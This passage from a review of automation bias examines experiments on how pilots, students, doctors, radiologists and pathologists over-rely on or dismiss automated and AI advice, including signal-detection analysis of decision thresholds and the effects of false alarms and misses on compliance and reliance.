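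Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in single tasks. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and checking the aid was complicated. They therefore proposed that automation bias depends on *verification complexity*, the amount of information the operator must gather and relate to judge the aid's output. An operator can check an alarm against one gauge, but checking a diagnosis may require a dozen readings and some knowledge of how they affect one another. On this view, competing tasks matter because they add to the same mental load.

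The proposal explains why a physician working on a single prescription can show the same bias as a pilot managing several systems. But the evidence for it is uneven. Lyell and Coiera describe the literature as fragmented, and few of the studies reported whether errors were significantly more common with the aid than without it. Tasks that are hard to check also tend to be hard to do, so it is difficult to attribute all the extra errors to the aid.

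A more direct test, a prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, did not support the idea. Neither interruptions nor more complex cases changed the number of automation bias errors. One possible defence of the idea is that looking up any one medicine remained easy, even though the complex cases had more medicines and patient details. This defence is only partial, since students had more details to compare with each reference.

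*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* also cites an earlier analysis of the same experiment, in which students who made omission errors had experienced *lower* cognitive load than those who avoided them. If overload had caused the errors, their load should have been higher. Checking was probably most of the work, so students who skipped it had an easier time. If so, a complicated check may cause errors by discouraging people from starting it, and measuring how burdened they felt would not reveal this.

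### How much evidence is enough

A recommendation may also change how much evidence an operator demands. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this with word puzzles. They showed participants sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present and, if so, which words supported it. Some sets contained words that suggested a theme that wasn't there. The researchers recruited 320 people in the United Kingdom through an online platform and analysed results from 290.

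One group worked without help. Three groups saw a yes-or-no recommendation: one saw it alone, one with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group used a *hypothesis-driven* screen, which let them explore the evidence but gave no recommendation. GPT-4 had produced the material in advance, and the researchers set its accuracy at 70%. Participants did ten trials with feedback and then ten without.

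Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which measures a person's decision threshold separately from the ability to tell two situations apart. With *H* as the hit rate and *F* as the false-alarm rate, the two measures are:

- sensitivity, *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)
- criterion, *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

The function *Z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, where 50% corresponds to zero. A higher *d′* means better discrimination. The criterion *c* is the decision threshold, and a positive value means the person is reluctant to say yes.

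Two people can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose that 50 of 100 puzzles contain the theme. One person finds 30 of the 50 themes and makes 10 false alarms, while another finds 40 and makes 20 false alarms. Each makes 30 errors and has a *d′* of 1.09, but the first, more cautious person has a criterion of 0.29 and the second has a criterion of −0.29. If a "yes" meant accusing somebody of a crime, the second person would have accused twice as many innocent people.

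Benk and Miller found no significant difference between the groups in overall accuracy or sensitivity, but the groups differed in their criterion, or threshold for saying yes. Compared with people working alone, those who saw only a recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower, those who also saw an explanation 0.34 lower, and those who also had exploration tools 0.21 lower. Participants with recommendations therefore said yes on less evidence, and adding an explanation didn't prevent this. The hypothesis-driven group's criterion was 0.09 lower, which was not statistically significant. This group was also slower, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision against 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

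The groups that saw a recommendation alone or with an explanation also lowered their thresholds between the first ten trials and the last ten, while the unaided and hypothesis-driven groups did not. All groups became better at telling real themes from false ones, and the hypothesis-driven group improved most.

It is less clear whether the shift should be called "hidden bias". The baseline criterion in Benk and Miller's statistical model was 1.16, so people started out very reluctant to say yes, and recommendations moved them toward neutral. For someone with a *d′* of 1, again an invented figure, lowering the criterion from 1.16 to 0.97 would raise hits from about 25% to 32% and false alarms from about 5% to 7%. That may well be an improvement in a puzzle, but it may not be for a forensic analyst looking for suspects, which is Benk and Miller's motivating example.

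The advantage of the hypothesis-driven screen is also uncertain. Its estimated shift of 0.09 has a standard error of 0.06, so the true shift could be as large as the 0.19 estimated for the group that saw only a recommendation. Each person's threshold in each phase came from only ten puzzles, so the individual measurements are noisy.

Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. Their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about the task, and they report that this knowledge improved sensitivity but did not predict the criterion. Equal susceptibility would mean that recommendations shifted the criterion as much for knowledgeable participants as for the others, which they would still need to show. The result is some reason to doubt that knowing the subject protects people, but it is weak evidence about radiologists or airline pilots.

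### Is infrequent checking a fault?

Calling an operator "complacent" implies that they should have checked more, but Moray and Inagaki objected that researchers often had no standard for how much checking was enough. When a source is reliable and changes slowly, checking it only occasionally can be the best use of an operator's time. Even an operator who checks at ideal intervals will miss some events that occur between checks, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency.

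Suppose checking a recommendation takes time *t* and always reveals a wrong output, and following a wrong output does harm equivalent to losing time *L*. If the aid is wrong with probability *q*, checking is worthwhile only when *qL* is greater than *t*. For example, if a check takes one minute and an undetected error is equivalent to losing 500 minutes, checking is worthwhile only when the aid fails more than once in 500 cases. An operator who wanted to minimise the total loss would never check an aid that fails once in 1,000 cases, and would miss every failure.

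Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, report a further objection from Moray, that talk of complacency blames operators for problems that often lie in the automated tool. They also cite Wickens and Dixon, who argue that operators know their aids are imperfect but depend on them anyway to save mental effort for other work. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* similarly suggests that operators under a heavy workload may stop tracking how well an aid performs and rely on their earlier judgement of it, because collecting new evidence takes more effort than it seems to be worth. This is a conjecture, since participants in the experiment had only one task, classifying vessels.

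Alberdi and colleagues object that the term "over-reliance" lumps together several causes. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays for specialists, called readers, who decide whether to call patients back for more tests. Earlier studies had found the software helpful or harmless on average. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on others. Some of the harm occurred among readers who said they did not trust the software.

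They describe several ways in which a reader might miss a cancer with the software but not without it:

- The reader searches the unmarked areas less thoroughly.
- The reader treats the absence of a mark as evidence that a suspicious area is harmless, although the designers meant the marks only to attract attention.
- The reader demands stronger signs of cancer before recalling a patient whose X-ray has no mark.
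- The reader spends so much time dismissing false marks that too little is left for the rest of the image.
- The reader sees a correct mark among many obviously false ones and dismisses them all.

The last two involve no over-reliance, since the reader is either overloaded by the aid or ignoring it. The higher threshold can be sensible because a clinic can recall only so many patients. If the software adds recalls, readers have a reason to be stricter about the doubtful cases it does not mark. They may then miss a few cancers they would have caught without the software but catch more overall.

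That threshold moves in the opposite direction to the one in Benk and Miller's experiment, but the two findings are compatible. Alberdi and colleagues consider cases that the aid leaves unmarked, whereas Benk and Miller calculated one threshold across all the puzzles. People may need less evidence to say yes when an aid says yes and more when it says no, a difference that would not be visible in a single average.

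Gadala (2017), in *Automation bias*, avoids specifying a cause by defining the term as any decision error that a person makes with an aid and would not have made without it. This definition covers overloaded readers as well as trusting ones, so a designer can no longer tell from a diagnosis of automation bias what to fix. Alberdi and colleagues give the example of requiring readers to record a provisional decision before they see the aid's marks. This might restore a full search, but it could do little about a raised threshold and could make time pressure worse.

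Parasuraman and Manzey accept that a missed failure alone does not establish complacency. They also require that the operator's monitoring fall below some standard and that performance suffer as a result. They point to diagnostic tasks like the life-support simulation, where researchers know exactly which readings an operator needs to verify a diagnosis and can compare them with the readings the operator opened.

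This answers the objection that there is no standard, but Moray could reasonably reply that the standard is wrong. Verifying every diagnosis completely may take more effort than preventing the failures is worth, and an operator who did so would lose much of the time the aid was supposed to save. The experimenters had told participants to check the diagnoses, so those who didn't were disobeying an instruction. Whether they were also irrational depends on how serious the consequences of an error were for them.

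One problem with the rational account is that it assumes the operator knows roughly how often the aid fails. In the example above, an operator would have to check about 1,500 cases without finding a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 500. Students in the life-support experiment had seen 36 correct diagnoses over the two sessions before the wrong one, which by the same calculation is compatible with a failure rate of up to 8%. An operator may have other grounds for confidence, such as the manufacturer's tests, but one who relies on experience and has stopped checking is no longer collecting the evidence that would justify the decision to stop.

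An experiment could separate the two views by telling operators the aid's true failure rate, paying them for correct decisions and charging them for each check. They would then learn nothing new about the aid's reliability from a long run of correct outputs, and the ideal amount of checking would stay the same during that run. If they started near that level and gradually fell below it, Parasuraman and Manzey's feedback loop would explain the decline better than rational sampling would. If they checked more when errors cost more and less when checks cost more, by roughly the ideal amounts, the results would favor Moray and Inagaki's view.

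Such an experiment would also need to record what operators took in. Rational sampling explains why someone might not open a reading, but it less easily explains why someone who makes the effort to open every reading still follows a wrong diagnosis. For X-rays, eye tracking could show whether a reader who missed an unmarked cancer had looked at it. Never looking at it would point to reduced search, while looking at it for some time and letting it pass would be more consistent with a raised threshold.

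## Experiments that measure automation bias

To measure automation bias, researchers need an estimate of what people would have decided without the aid, because an operator can agree with an aid without being influenced by it. Suppose an operator and an aid judge yes-or-no cases separately, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in 82% of cases even if the operator never sees the aid's output. Agreement with a wrong output does not prove bias either, because the operator might have made the same mistake alone.

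### Three ways to measure the aid's influence

The most direct method is to give one group the decision aid, withhold it from another, and compare the groups' errors on cases the aid gets wrong. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, they can attribute extra errors in the aided group to the aid, but they cannot tell which individuals it misled. They also cannot tell whether those people failed to check its advice or checked it and still deferred to it.

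In a reversal count, each person judges a case alone and later judges it again with advice, and the researchers count the correct answers that turned wrong after wrong advice. But people also change their answers for other reasons. A pathologist who estimates that 27% of the cells in an image are tumour cells may say 23% two weeks later without any advice. Unless participants also judge some cases twice unaided, researchers cannot tell how many reversals come from this inconsistency.

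Some experiments give all participants the aid and compare their accuracy when the aid is right and when it is wrong. The gap shows how closely people's answers follow the aid's, but it combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. If people score 60% alone, 80% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice, the gap is 30 points, but wrong advice caused only 10 of them. If the aid tends to fail on hard cases, part of the gap would exist without the aid.

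### Pilots and students in simulated cockpits

The best-known aviation result comes from a 1992 simulator study by Mosier, Palmer and Degani, in which a checklist told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of pilots followed the advice when the checklist was automated, although cockpit instruments contradicted it, compared with 25% when the checklist was traditional. Automating the checklist therefore raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points. Jovchevski and colleagues do not give the number of pilots, so the precision of that estimate is unclear.

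The NASA-funded report *Automation* describes five studies with students. The first tested whether omission errors are more than ordinary lapses from watching gauges for a long time. Eighty students completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong directions on six others. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

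Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.18. Both groups watched the same displays for the same length of time, so fatigue and boredom cannot explain the difference. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directions.

The aid still improved the students' overall performance, from 83.7 correct responses out of 100 to 88.7. Students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. At these rates, the aid would stop being useful if it failed on about one event in five, assuming students kept following it just as readily, which they probably wouldn't.

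On average, the students underestimated the aid. They thought it announced 81% of events, but it announced 94%. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. The more often students thought it gave wrong directions, the fewer errors they made, but this may only mean that the students who noticed its mistakes were the ones who avoided them. Having the aid did not significantly improve tracking with the joystick, which somewhat weakens the attentional explanation that operators neglect the automated task to do better at the manual one.

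In the second study, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, all with the aid. Pairs made about as many errors as individuals, although the second member of each pair also had to solve multiplication problems and so did not monitor full time. Students whose training covered automation bias made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 after the standard training, but they made no fewer omission errors.

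In the other three studies, students did not have to look for evidence. They read about an emergency in which a computer and the gauges disagreed, for instance about which of two engines was failing. The researchers told them how often each source was right and asked which they would follow. On average, the students favoured neither source, and in the engine scenario they mostly followed whichever was more reliable. The researchers concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check, rather than because they discount what they find.

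This is reasonable evidence for what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias. But the experimenters had pointed out the contradiction and given each source's reliability as a number. A pilot has to notice the contradiction and guess the reliabilities, so the result does not rule out that pilots defer to automation in a cockpit. Individuals also differed in ways the averages do not show. In the engine scenario, students' scores clustered around two values, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges.

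In the scenarios about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor, only one source indicated a need for action, and students tended to follow that source whether it was the computer or the gauges. This makes many counts of commission errors hard to interpret, because aids usually recommend doing something while the instruments indicate that nothing is wrong. Some apparent deference to the aid may be a preference for acting.

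### Prescribing with and without alerts

In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students made 0.56 errors per scenario without the aid, 0.14 when it was correct and 1.42 when it was faulty, counting omission and commission errors together. On these figures, the aid would reduce errors overall if it were faulty in fewer than about a third of scenarios. In the experiment, it was faulty in half of the scenarios that included it.

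The break-even point is very different for the two kinds of error. The aid could fail in more than half of scenarios before students prescribed more dangerous medicines than they did without it, because working alerts prevented so many of these errors. For safe medicines, the limit is about 4%, because students rarely left one out unless it triggered a false alert. Treating the errors as equal also ignores their severity. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangerous prescriptions as potentially lethal and five as serious.

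The students had an average age of 24, and only seven of the 120 reported any training in electronic prescribing. Practising doctors would know more about the medicines but would also have dismissed more alerts, so it is hard to guess whether they would do better.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious they looked on a standard scale. A supposed AI product suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten, to establish its credibility, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

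| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is large in every group, but this comparison does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without suggestions. They would presumably have made some of the errors anyway, and the very experienced radiologists may have done better partly because they read images more accurately in general. The radiologists also did not simply copy the suggestions, since they misrated about a fifth of the images that came with correct ones.

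In an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, which Sánchez also describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. This omission effect in practising specialists is about as large as the one in the student flight simulation. The readers' gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong, which suggests that the prompts affected how they searched the image as well as how they judged it. The size of the effect is very uncertain, however, because the study had only ten readers and used cases chosen to contain many AI errors.

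### Correct judgements reversed by wrong advice

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students. Participants classified 21 images of children's eardrums as showing an acute infection, fluid without acute infection, or a normal ear. Immediately afterwards, they judged the same images in a new order, with probabilities from a supposed AI. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities, which pointed to the right diagnosis for 18 images and the wrong one for three.

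| First answer | Aid's suggestion | Number of judgements | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 3,132 | 2,848 (91%) |
| Correct | Wrong | 322 | 148 (46%) |
| Wrong | Correct | 1,530 | 784 (51%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 455 | 44 (10%) |

Participants abandoned 174 of the 322 correct answers that the aid contradicted, or 54%. They also abandoned 9% of the correct answers that the aid supported, presumably out of ordinary inconsistency. If inconsistency was equally common in both cases, wrong advice accounts for about 45 of those 54 percentage points. But inconsistency may have been more common on the three images with wrong advice, because those were harder. The figures are also approximate because the counts imply that 70% of final answers were correct, while the paper reports 75%.

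The experiment also shows that comparing accuracy under correct and wrong advice can overstate the effect of the advice. With the aid, participants judged 83% of the images correctly when its advice was correct and 25% when it was wrong, a gap of 58 points. Working alone, they had scored 67% and 41% on the same two sets of images, a gap of 26 points. The advice therefore raised accuracy by 16 points when it was correct and lowered it by 16 points when it was wrong.

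The pathology experiment mentioned earlier, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), used a working AI system instead of invented advice. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first on their own and again two weeks later with the system's predictions. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one kind of DNA test requires at least 25% tumour cells.

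Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, since wrong advice reversed a correct judgement in 38 of 560 aided estimates. Those 560 include estimates where the aid was right or the expert had been wrong to begin with, so the rate is not directly comparable with the 54% in the otitis experiment. Calculated the same way, the otitis rate is 3% (174 of 5,439). A low rate of this kind may only mean that people had few opportunities to be misled.

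Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the aid moved each estimate. If *I* is the initial estimate, *A* the aid's estimate and *F* the final one, the *weight of advice* is:

(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

A pathologist who first says 20%, sees advice of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of 0.5. The researchers used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1:

|*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

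The average was 0.51, which they describe as a moderate anchoring effect, meaning that the advice pulled the pathologists' estimates towards it. This was not necessarily a mistake, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually a good way to combine them. With no time limit, the pathologists' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they used the aid.

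The measure may also exaggerate the aid's influence. A pathologist who starts at 20%, sees advice of 40% and ends at 15% has moved away from the advice but still gets a score of 0.17. A separate statistical model gave the aid's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the pathologist's initial estimate a weight of 0.55. But both estimates depend on how many tumour cells are in the image, so a pathologist making a second estimate would tend to move closer to an accurate aid's estimate even without seeing it.

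For half of the images, the pathologists had only ten seconds. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice 19 times with the time limit and 19 times without it. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the limit and 19 without it, but with so few cases and such wide variation, this difference could easily be chance. The average weight of advice rose from 0.48 without the limit to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. Time pressure therefore seems to have made the pathologists rely on the aid slightly more, without making them abandon more correct judgements.

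### Errors planted in a language model's advice

Qazi and colleagues tested advice from a large language model in a randomised trial, which Sánchez summarises. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group could consult the model's unmodified suggestions on six written cases. For the other group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately, though Sánchez does not say by how much.

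Physicians in the trial were still susceptible to automation bias after taking the course. Because every participant had taken it, the trial cannot show whether the course helped. The control group also had advice, so some of the difference between the groups may come from losing the benefit of good suggestions. The trial therefore does not establish whether physicians who saw the planted errors did worse than they would have done without advice.

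Most of these experiments also do not show whether the effect depends on the advice coming from a machine. In the trust game described earlier, only advice labelled as AI-generated had a significant effect. But when Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same incorrect advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, it reduced diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. Some of what researchers call automation bias in medicine may therefore be a general tendency to take advice when unsure. If so, persuading doctors that computers are fallible might not prevent many of the resulting errors.

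### Ignoring an aid that is right

Operators can also give an aid too little weight. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) asked five cardiologists to read 200 heart ultrasound scans with and without an aid that detects severe narrowing of the aortic valve. Half of the patients had severe disease, and the aid flagged every severe case. The cardiologists identified 79.4% of the severe cases alone and 83.8% with the aid, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 9.2 percentage points). Even with the aid, they missed about one in six of the severe cases it had flagged.

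Most of the errors were in patients whose scans showed severe narrowing by valve area but a relatively low pressure difference across the valve. None of the five cardiologists consistently accepted the aid's output, and those who accepted it more often tended to improve more. All five read faster with the aid, by 24% on average.

The researchers had developed the aid, and their affiliations include the company Echo IQ. Its perfect score may partly reflect how the study defined severe disease, since that definition used measurements and the aid applies guideline criteria to scan measurements. The aid also flagged 18 of the 50 moderate cases, so cardiologists had some reason to question a flag. But 100 of its 118 flags in this set of scans were correct, so it is hard to justify rejecting so many of them.

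The otitis experiment suggests a similar problem among many more people. Participants corrected 51% of their mistakes when the aid gave the right answer, and abandoned 54% of their correct answers when it contradicted them. They evidently had trouble telling its good advice from bad. Copying the aid every time would have given the right answer on 86% of the images, compared with the participants' reported 75%. Participants abandoned 174 correct answers and corrected 784 mistakes, and making them more sceptical would probably have reduced both numbers.

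Sánchez also describes a trial by Goh and colleagues of 50 physicians working through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, now an old model, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why physicians with access to GPT-4 scored lower than the model alone. They may have dismissed good suggestions or asked it poor questions.

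Knowing that a machine produced the advice may also lead experts to correct it more. Parker (2026) reports in a news article, *Humans Monitoring AI*, on a randomised experiment by Goulas and co-workers, published in *PNAS Nexus*. Education experts reviewed identical grading recommendations labelled as coming from an AI or from a human. When a recommendation seemed too harsh, they raised the grade more if they believed the recommendation came from an AI. The article gives a difference of 22% but defines it poorly, and at one point suggests that the AI label relaxed the experts' judgement, which is hard to reconcile with larger corrections. Even if the experts did correct the AI more, this was a fault only if it moved grades further from what the students deserved.

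### How realistic the error rates are

Researchers often make an aid fail much more frequently than a hospital or airline would accept, so that participants encounter enough errors without having to review too many cases. If an aid were wrong once in 100 cases, each radiologist would have to read about 1,200 mammograms to encounter 12 errors.

| Experiment | Type of aid | How often it was wrong |
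|---|---|---|
| Student flights, *Automation* | Simulated | 12 of 100 events |
| Prescribing, Lyell and colleagues | Simulated | Half of the aided scenarios |
| Mammograms, Dratsch and colleagues | Simulated | 12 of 40 images, after 10 correct ones |
| Eardrums, Hedman and colleagues | Simulated | 3 of 21 images |
| Written cases, Qazi and colleagues | Language model with planted errors | 3 of 6 cases |
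| Tumour cells, Rosbach and colleagues | Working AI system | Substantial errors on about half of the images |
| Heart scans, Playford and colleagues | Working AI system | 18 false alarms in 200 scans |

Experiments could underestimate or overestimate automation bias. Participants who notice frequent errors may become more careful than they would be with a more accurate aid, but they may also check less than they would at work because no patient or passenger is at risk. When the advice is invented, the researcher chooses which cases the aid gets wrong, and a real system might make errors that are easier or harder for people to catch.

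The harm in practice depends on how often people receive wrong advice, multiplied by how often they follow it. Suppose an aid contradicts 2% of a doctor's correct diagnoses and the doctor follows it 54% of the time, as in the otitis experiment. The aid then turns about 1% of the correct diagnoses into wrong ones. Its benefit on other cases could easily be larger.

Trials in ordinary practice directly measure whether the benefits of AI support outweigh the errors it causes. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez reviews, researchers randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. If the AI had caused them to overlook many cancers that it did not mark, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. The rates of these cancers were 1.55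 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some radiologists may still have missed cancers because of the AI, but there is no sign that these misses outweighed the extra detections.

### Where the reviews disagree

Reviews agree that automation bias occurs in many kinds of work, but they do not offer one reliable estimate of its size. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier reviews of medical studies, which reported that wrong advice raises the likelihood of an incorrect judgement by 26% and that people accept it over their own correct answer in 6% to 11% of cases. These figures do not conflict, because they measure different things.

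A percentage increase also depends heavily on how often people make errors without the aid. In the otitis experiment, errors on the images with wrong advice rose from 59% to 75%, an increase of about 27%. Omission errors rose by 58% in the prescribing experiment. In the student flight simulation, they were more than 13 times as common with the aid, mainly because students without it missed almost nothing.

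Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on medical AI comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is, whereas the evidence of benefit comes from larger trials. He points out that researchers usually design trials to detect benefits, so this imbalance may reflect trial design more than the effects of the aids. His review is also limited because he selected the studies alone and did not aim to be exhaustive.

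Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, searched more systematically and included 35 studies with 19,774 participants. But their search required terms such as "automation bias", "over-reliance" or "cognitive bias". It might miss a study of cardiologists who ignored correct advice, so the review probably covers excessive reliance better than insufficient reliance.

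Lyell and Coiera proposed that people over-rely on an aid more when its output is hard to check, whereas Romeo and Conti conclude that greater verification effort reduces complacency. Both claims can be true if the first concerns the effort a task demands and the second concerns the effort a person actually makes.

Romeo and Conti report that earlier reviews found experience may reduce over-reliance without eliminating it. Dratsch's radiologists and Rosbach's pathologists both fit this pattern. The pathologists' weight of advice fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-level scale of experience, though only two of the 28 had less than five years' experience. However, Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

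In the otitis study, which group lost more accuracy depends on how the loss is measured. On the three images with wrong advice, the accuracy of doctors with at least 11 years' experience fell from 56% to 36%, and that of medical students fell from 35% to 17%. The experienced doctors lost slightly more in percentage points but a smaller share of their unaided accuracy. They remained more accurate than the students mainly because they were more accurate without advice.

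Experience may reduce reliance on an aid whether the aid is right or wrong. Playford and colleagues thought that their more experienced cardiologists were less receptive to the aid, although with five readers the difference was not statistically significant. Such resistance would protect a cardiologist from a bad aid, but the aid in this study had flagged every severe case.

The evidence on time pressure is also mixed. Earlier reviews, as Romeo and Conti summarise them, conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more likely. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people relied on automation more when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. Their own experiment used a ten-second countdown, which is a poor imitation of the pressure pathologists face at work, where it usually comes from the number of cases waiting. A pathologist with a long queue can still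 spend an extra minute on a doubtful image but has to decide which images deserve it, and an aid's prediction may influence that choice too.

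## How a system's pattern of errors affects complacency

An operator who knows only an aid's accuracy has little basis for deciding which of its outputs to check. The operator needs to know the aid's error profile: how often it errs, in which direction, on which cases, and how consistently over time. A more accurate aid can miss four times as many problems as a less accurate one.

Suppose two aids review the same 20,000 cases, of which 200 (1%) contain a problem. Aid A flags 90% of the problems and 5% of the harmless cases. Aid B flags 60% of the problems and 0.5% of the harmless cases.

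| | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems flagged | 180 | 120 |
| Problems missed | 20 | 80 |
| False alarms | 990 | 99 |
| Harmless cases passed in silence | 18,810 | 19,701 |
| Accuracy | 18,990 of 20,000 (95%) | 19,821 of 20,000 (99%) |
| Alarms that are real | 180 of 1,170 (15%) | 120 of 219 (55%) |
| Silent cases that hide a problem | 20 of 18,830 (about 1 in 940) | 80 of 19,781 (about 1 in 250) |

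Because 99% of the cases are harmless, accuracy depends mostly on how rarely an aid raises a false alarm, which is why Aid B is more accurate. A broken aid that never raised an alarm would be right in 99% of cases, almost as many as Aid B.

The two aids are about equally good at telling problems from harmless cases. Their sensitivity, *d′*, is 2.93 for A and 2.83 for B, but B has a much higher decision threshold, with a criterion of 1.16 against 0.18. A manufacturer could make A behave much like B by raising its threshold. Compared with B, A catches 60 more problems and raises 891 more false alarms, or about 15 for each extra problem caught. The extra alarms are worthwhile if each takes a minute to check and a missed problem may kill someone, but not if every alarm stops a production line.

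An operator who handles 100 cases a day gets about six alarms from Aid A, five of them false, and the aid misses a problem about once every ten days. Aid B gives about one alarm a day and misses a problem every two or three days, and slightly more than half of its alarms are real. So A's operator has reason to doubt the alarms but trust the aid when it gives none, and B's operator has reason to do the opposite.

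However, B's operator may never find this out. Checking an alarm usually reveals whether it was false, but a missed problem may be discovered months later in another department, or not at all. An operator who gets one alarm a day and hears of few misses could easily think that B is nearly faultless.

A's advantage can also disappear if the operator doubts its alarms. If the operator dismisses one alarm in three without looking, and those alarms are as likely to be real as the rest, the operator finds only 120 problems through A's alarms, the same number as through B's.

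### Reliance and compliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies warning systems, distinguished two ways an operator can follow an aid. *Compliance* is acting because the aid signals, and *reliance* is doing nothing because it is silent. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that both terms describe observable behaviour, whatever its cause. A physician who overrides an alert is not complying, whether the reason is distrust of the software or lack of time.

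Asking operators how much they trust an aid is a poor substitute for watching what they do. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports an experiment in which trust in an aid correlated with compliance at 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in compliance.

The distinction matters for complacency because false alarms and misses give an operator different reasons to change behaviour. If Aid A's false alarms doubled, the share of its alarms that were real would fall from 15% to 8%, but the chance of a problem in a case with no alarm would barely change, from 1 in 940 to 1 in 890. If its misses doubled instead, the chance of a missed problem in such a case would double to about 1 in 470, while the share of real alarms would fall only from 15% to 14%. An operator who tracked these probabilities would therefore comply less with alarms if false alarms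 increased, and rely less on the absence of an alarm if misses increased.

### Whether false alarms and misses do separate damage

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested this prediction in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They had 32 students perform a tracking task while monitoring a system with an aid that was prone to either false alarms or misses. The aid prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance, as predicted. The one prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more.

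False alarms hardly change the chance that there is a problem when the aid is silent, so their extra effect on reliance is hard to explain as a calculation by the students. More likely, the students formed one general opinion of the aid from the errors they noticed, and false alarms are easy to notice. The finding that misses did not affect compliance is less certain, because an experiment with 32 people could easily fail to detect a small effect.

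Lower reliance can be useful if it makes the operator look at the raw data. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* cites a driving-simulator study in which false alarms had benefits over perfect alarms. Drivers who had learned to ignore the unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard. Dixon found the same loss of reliance, but along with worse performance. A driver has to watch the road anyway, but an operator who is busy with another task may have to leave it to check the raw data.

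Driving studies have had mixed results on whether compliance falls steadily as false alarms increase. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* reports two experiments on detecting hazards in moving road scenes. In one, the warnings' only errors were misses. In the other, the warnings also gave false alarms, and participants ignored them whether their reliability was high or low. Some earlier studies had found that people's performance rose and fell with a warning system's reliability, while others had found similar compliance across different false-alarm rates. One possible reason is that people can often judge a road hazard for themselves, so a few false alarms may be enough to make the warning seem unnecessary.

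Better sensors cannot always prevent false alarms. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* notes that drivers need time to prepare, but the earlier an alert comes, the more likely the threat is to disappear before it reaches them. For example, an ambulance might turn off the road. The system would have detected it correctly, but the driver would experience a false alarm and might be less inclined to respond next time.

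This assumes that operators discover which alarms are false. When they can't, they may obey them. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports experiments in which people searched for rare cancers using software that marked suspicious areas. They wrongly reported cancer more often when the software marked the wrong place than when it marked nothing. The students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment also tended to obey false alerts. False alarms probably lead to disuse where operators can recognise them quickly, and to commission errors where they can't.

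### Steady and varying reliability

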